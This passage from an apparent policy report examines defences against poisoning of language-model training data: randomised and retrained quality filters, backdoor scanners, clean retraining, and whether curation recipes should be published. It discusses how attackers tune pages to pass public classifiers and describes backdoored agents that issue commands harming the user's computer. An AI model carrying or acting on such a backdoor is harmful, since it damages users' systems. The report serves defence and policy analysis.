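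The gains are not always large. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review, describes a filter that added random noise to its weights. On some datasets, this only reduced attackers' success rate from 80% to 65%. The noisy filter was mostly accurate, so attackers could still learn how it worked from its responses to test messages.

These results apply only partly to training data. Part of the benefit in spam filtering comes from confusing attackers who send test messages, and a curation filter never receives test messages. If a recipe kept a random half of the pages near its cut-off, 500 poisoned pages in that range would become 250 on average. The attacker could make up for this by posting twice as many, or by writing pages that scored above the random range. Choosing at random between very different classifiers should work better, because a page would be sure of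 passing only if it scored well on all of them.

Retraining the filter for each crawl avoids some of these problems. If the developer trains a new classifier after the crawl, attackers can't tune text to its exact weights, and publishing the classifier later doesn't help anyone poison that crawl.

Lowd and Meek found frequent retraining effective against spam, but no one seems to have tested it on filters for training data. Retraining a small classifier like fastText should take little compute, although developers would have to score all the text again and find new training examples. If DCLM's classifier were retrained with the same chatbot answers and Reddit posts as its good examples, it would probably favour much the same style, and poisoned text written to fool the old version might still pass.

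### Tracing poison after training

If somebody discovers a planted behaviour, developers can search the corpus for its trigger or output and remove the documents responsible. If the corpus is open, outsiders can search it too. Text searches don't help with Poison Fountain, because its output keeps changing, so Zhang and colleagues identified its pages through Common Crawl's records of addresses and times. Developers who keep such records can remove everything from a source once they learn it is poisoned.

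A text search would also miss the poison made by Bouaziz and colleagues, because that poison never contains the behaviour it trains into the model. Even if a search finds the poison, a developer who has already trained a model on it still has to retrain the model or remove the behaviour in some other way.

### Scanning the trained model

Scanners look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a Microsoft scanner called Trigger in the Haystack. It tries to make a model reproduce memorised poisoned text, picks out recurring strings, and tests whether they affect the model as a trigger would. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about one in five.

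The tests covered models with up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. It might also be less able to detect a backdoor planted through 250 web documents, because a model that trained on each document only once may not have memorised any of them well enough to reproduce it.

Another approach searches for text related to the trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), one model's backdoor responded to a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment first, although none of them set off the backdoor. That could give an investigator a lead, but they would still have to work out the trigger.

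*ToxScreen* (2026) should make it easier to compare such methods. It provides about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and measures whether a method can recover the trigger. Some of these models had unusual scores on truthfulness tests or became easier to jailbreak in general, which might help expose them. But Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a normal score doesn't rule out a backdoor.

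Nobody seems to have tested a scanner on a model that acquired its backdoor from a few hundred documents during web-scale pretraining. A scan straight after pretraining might also miss a backdoor like Hu and colleagues', which mostly appeared only after fine-tuning.

### Removing or containing a backdoor

Further training on clean text weakens backdoors even when the developer doesn't know the trigger, but it works slowly. Souly and colleagues followed only three mixtures of poisoned and clean data and could not explain why the backdoor faded faster in some than in others. A developer who suspects a backdoor therefore can't tell in advance how much clean training would be enough. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, which removed backdoors more effectively without using the trigger.

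For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to limit what the model can do. Whatever the trigger, their poisoned agent must issue a command to harm the user's computer. Developers can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it as few permissions as possible, allow only approved commands, or require a person to confirm risky ones. These restrictions make an agent slower or less useful, and Hu and colleagues did not test them against their backdoor. The restrictions also don't protect against a planted opinion, because a model can express one without issuing a command.

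## Should curation recipes be published?

Publishing a recipe lets attackers test their text against it in private. Some defences might make up for this, but researchers have tried few of them on real training data. Developers who publish anyway do so mainly for scientific reasons.

### What researchers gain

Before DCLM, people proposing a new filter often compared models that also differed in design, training settings or computing budget. Li and colleagues point out that such comparisons can't show whether the data made the difference. DCLM avoids this problem, and Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments with it. For models with about 7 billion parameters, accuracy on MMLU ranged from 35% to 44% depending only on the details of the quality filter.

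Groups with little computing power can run useful experiments of this kind. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of building a dataset, and the scores of models with 412 million parameters correlated well (0.84) with those of models with 6.9 billion. Training a smaller model takes 26 hours on a single H100 chip, against 3,700 hours for a larger one, so a university group can get a rough first answer with less than 1% of the computing time. The finished corpus also saves computing. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much computation to train.

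Soldaini and colleagues released Dolma so that others could inspect it. They define openness as sharing the data and documenting how they curated it. If a model outputs somebody's address or does suspiciously well on a test, a researcher who has the corpus can search it for the address or the test questions. Because anyone would be able to download Dolma, the team left out Books3, a collection of books at the centre of copyright lawsuits, and removed personal information.

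Dolma was also meant to resemble the training data of closed models, so that people could study those models indirectly. This argument has limits, because Dolma's developers could copy only the practices they knew about. In Reflection's tests, the public classifiers agreed poorly with the company's own judgements, which suggests that a public filter can be a bad guide to a private one.

*Accelerating the Science of Language Models* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) describes the release of the first OLMo model. Anyone can reconstruct which documents the model trained on in each batch and download more than 500 checkpoints, saved about every 4 billion tokens. If somebody found a poisoned page in the corpus, they could compare the checkpoints from just before and just after the model trained on it, which no outsider can do with a closed model.

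Groeneveld and colleagues also hope to spare others from repeating expensive work. The saving can be large for groups without their own crawl. Soldaini and colleagues estimate that their software could filter the 200 terabytes of raw text behind Dolma in five days on one large rented server. A group that downloads the finished corpus doesn't need the server.

### What outside testing has found

Much of the evidence on whether poisoned text gets through filters exists because developers published their recipes. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues could run Poison Fountain's output through four recipes because the rules and classifiers were public. They could also confirm that a tarpit page had reached FineWeb because that corpus was public. Graf and colleagues based their inclusion probability on Olmo 3's filters, and they warn that other recipes may give different results.

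Research on the effects of data poisoning has also relied on open models. Souly and colleagues could resume Pythia's training from the halfway point and follow the original procedure exactly, because its developers had released the complete code, checkpoints from throughout training and the internal state of the training software.

A company with a secret recipe can run all these tests itself, and some may have done so. But outsiders cannot check the results or find weaknesses the company missed. Outsiders found several weaknesses in DCLM's published classifier, including its high scores for Iocaine's pages of disconnected words.

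However, finding a weakness in a released filter doesn't repair it. When programmers fix a flaw in open-source software, users can install the new version. With a classifier, somebody would have to train a better one, and users would then have to filter their data again. Any model already trained on the previously filtered data would not change.

### What attackers gain

Graf and colleagues argue that open-data models are easier to target, although nobody has yet measured how much easier. They found no significant gain from feedback in their revision experiment, but they tested only the wording of short comments.

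Developers of models for languages with little text online may be easier targets, because an attacker needs fewer pages to make up a large share of the web text in such a language. An open project in one of these languages would face this risk as well as the risk of publishing its filtering recipe. The shortage of text matters most for harms that depend on the fraction of training data that is poisoned. A backdoor that needs a fixed number of documents would need about as many in these languages as in English, although the attacker might have fewer pages to post them on.

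Reuse adds another risk, because developers who share a filter also share its weaknesses. Suppose five developers each keep 10% of pages, and an attacker has tuned a page to guarantee that it passes one particular filter. If all five developers use that filter, all five keep the page. If only one uses it, the other four use different filters, and the tuning doesn't transfer, an average of 1.4 developers keep the page (1 + 4 × 0.1). In practice, some of the tuning would probably transfer, which would narrow the gap.

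Sharing a filter doesn't change the average number of corpora that a page enters if nobody has tuned the page to pass. A page with a 10% chance of passing would enter an average of 0.5 of the five corpora either way, though with a shared filter it would enter all five or none. The extra danger therefore comes from text tuned to pass the filter, and from developers who apply the same public filter to new pages.

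Groeneveld and colleagues accept that openness carries risks, but argue that a stricter licence for OLMo would not have removed the overall risk, because other teams had already released comparable models under permissive terms. Their argument is about misuse of the model, and it applies only partly to filters. Attackers who can study DCLM's classifier would learn little from another one trained on the same examples. But they would learn something new if a developer released a very different classifier, such as Reflection's in-house model.

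### Does a quality filter have a key?

People who favour publication often cite Kerckhoffs's principle. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Modern encryption follows this rule. Its standard methods are public, but a message encrypted with a 128-bit key is safe because an attacker would have to search about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys.

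A key of this kind has properties that no part of a quality filter shares:

- An almost correct key is useless, whereas an almost correct copy of a classifier gives almost correct scores.
- The owner can replace a key in an instant. Replacing a classifier means finding new examples and scoring billions of pages again.
- Without the key, an attacker has practically no chance. Poison Fountain's prose beat the cut-off of DCLM's classifier 42.6% of the time, as far as anyone knows without any tuning.

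Keeping the cut-off secret is no more effective, since an attacker can aim well above it. A random choice made after the crawl works better because nobody can know it in advance, but an attacker can compensate by posting more pages. A private second filter is harder to get around, but attackers may still be able to approximate it.

A quality filter has no key because its makers built it to find useful training text, not to keep anyone out. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore implies that developers shouldn't count the filter as a security measure, whether or not they publish it, but it doesn't imply that they should publish everything. If they have other defences that work against an informed attacker, they lose little by publishing the filter. Otherwise, secrecy may still make attacks somewhat harder, and the principle gives them no reason to give that up.

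### Who moves last

Souly and colleagues faced a similar choice, since their finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor might encourage people to attempt such attacks. They decided the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. Because defenders can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has acted, a public warning should help them more than attackers, especially if they had assumed such attacks were impossible.

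This reasoning works for a warning, but it can fail for a filter. Suppose a developer downloads DCLM's classifier, released in June 2024, and uses it unchanged on pages that went online in 2026. The attacker has had at least a year and a half to study the classifier before posting poisoned pages. The developer still filters last, but the attacker has already tested those pages on the same classifier.

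After publishing a recipe, the developer can still add a check that the attacker could not have tested pages against, such as a classifier trained after the crawl or a review of unusual groups of pages. If the corpus is open, outsiders can also help inspect it, and this can continue for years. Outside inspection helps most with poison that somebody can recognise, and less with fluent pages that contain nothing odd.

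Souly and colleagues described their experiments in detail but withheld the code and data that might have made an attack easier. Developers can likewise publish most of a curation recipe and withhold the parts that might help an attacker.

### Releasing some parts and not others

| Part of the recipe | Scientific value | What it tells an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Method, including the kinds of training examples | Others can build a similar recipe and question its choices | Which style and subjects to imitate, and how to train a rough copy of the classifier |
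| Code | Others can repeat the rules exactly and find mistakes | Which rules a page would fail |
| Classifier weights | Others can reproduce the scores and test the classifier on new text | The exact score of any draft |
| Cut-offs | Others can rebuild the same selection | How high a score is enough |
| Corpus | Others can search for private data, leaked tests and poison, and can train on it | Which sites and pages tend to survive, and whether a planted page got in |
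| Dates of past crawls | Others can tell which pages the data could include | Very little about that corpus, because nobody can add pages to an old snapshot |

The table treats the parts separately, but some of them reveal others. For example, an attacker who has the corpus and the weights can work out the cut-off, and one who has the exact training examples and settings hardly needs the weights.

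At a minimum, a developer could publish a description of the method, but this would leave out important details. Two teams could both truthfully say they used a fastText classifier to keep the best 10% of pages and still end up with very different models. Li and colleagues' nine-point spread on MMLU shows how much these details matter.

The classifier's weights are the part of a recipe that most helps an attacker tune text to pass the filter. A developer can avoid most of this risk by releasing the weights after the last crawl and training a new classifier for the next one. Olmo 3's release is a precedent for the first step. Researchers still get everything, but later. However, other developers may run the old classifier on new pages, which the original team can discourage but not prevent.

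Delaying release does less to protect the information in a corpus. A site whose pages passed the filters in 2024 will probably still publish long English articles with ordinary punctuation in 2026, so an attacker can use the old corpus to choose where to post, even if the next classifier is completely different. But the corpus is also what outsiders most need in order to find poison. If the developer withheld it, attackers would have to guess which sites to use, but only the developer could search for the poison.

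Publishing the dates of past crawls is much easier to justify. It helps researchers a good deal and gives attackers little beyond a hint about when the next crawl might take place.

### What the rules require

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Under its definition, developers must give enough information about their training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This includes how they selected, processed and filtered the data. They must also release the complete code for these steps, and that code must fully specify the filtering.

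The definition doesn't mention the weights of a quality classifier, but it would be hard to call the code a full specification without them, since nobody could repeat the selection. A developer who kept a second filter secret for security would probably also fail to meet the definition. A developer who published the filter when the model was released could still meet it, because the requirements apply to a system that developers have made available.

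*The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, doesn't require developers to release all their training data. In explaining this choice, the organisation acknowledges critics who want full access to the data for reproducibility, transparency and security. It replies that requiring this would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of systems trained only on open data. These critics think disclosure improves security, whereas the worry about poisoning is that disclosure weakens it.

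Nobody has to follow the Open Source Initiative's definition, but the European Union's AI Act is law. It obliges developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The form they must fill in comes from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Among other things, developers have to give:

- the names of the large public datasets they used;
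- the names of their crawlers and the period of collection;
- the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by the amount of content (smaller companies can list fewer);
- the amount of text, in one of three bands, the middle one running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

Developers don't have to describe their quality filters. The Commission says it designed the form to protect trade secrets, including "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". Developers must outline how they remove illegal content, but not how they select data to make a model more capable, which the Commission expressly excludes. They can also keep the exact mix of sources to themselves.

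This division is odd from a security point of view. Developers must disclose the list of domains, which would help an attacker decide where to post, but may withhold their choice of filter for commercial reasons, even though it is the filter that might help an attacker decide what to write. The domain list would also help defenders, because outsiders could check whether a developer relies heavily on sites that anyone can edit.

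According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty also covers open-source models. The Commission could begin enforcing it on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### What closed developers disclosed in 2026

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a seven-page form dated 2 September. In it, OpenAI reports using more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including some from Common Crawl, but doesn't say which snapshots it used. It says it filtered the data for quality and safety, without explaining how. Where the form asks for domain names, OpenAI gives categories such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals".

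An attacker could learn from the form's dates that text posted in the spring of 2026 could have reached a model that went on sale in September. OpenAI's own crawler collected pages until about May 2026, and some of the other data is from as late as August, less than a month before the model's release. But an attacker can't tell from the form whether any given page would have passed the filters.

Anthropic disclosed similarly little about filtering when it released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It names deduplication and classification among its cleaning methods. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article about the release, lists the models' training data and methods as undisclosed.

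Early disclosures under a California law on training data have been similarly general. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions without details of particular datasets in their first filings, in line with the law's request for a "high-level summary".

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the European summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe its method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. The lab scores each summary on up to 242 points for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it). In January 2026, the researchers could find only five summaries. By early December, the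 lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80, along with 46 models that seemed to need one but had none.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 | Pleias | A | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
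| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The grades reflect how well each summary serves copyright holders and others with legal rights, so they are only a loose guide to how open developers are about their filters. A developer could earn an A without describing its quality classifier, because the form doesn't cover it.

Some of the missing details would help outsiders detect poison. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) notes that most developers name Common Crawl but not the version they used, and that none lists the specific sites it crawled. Common Crawl has stored at least 14 documents from Poison Fountain. If a developer named the versions it used, outsiders could tell whether those documents were in its raw data without learning anything about its filter.
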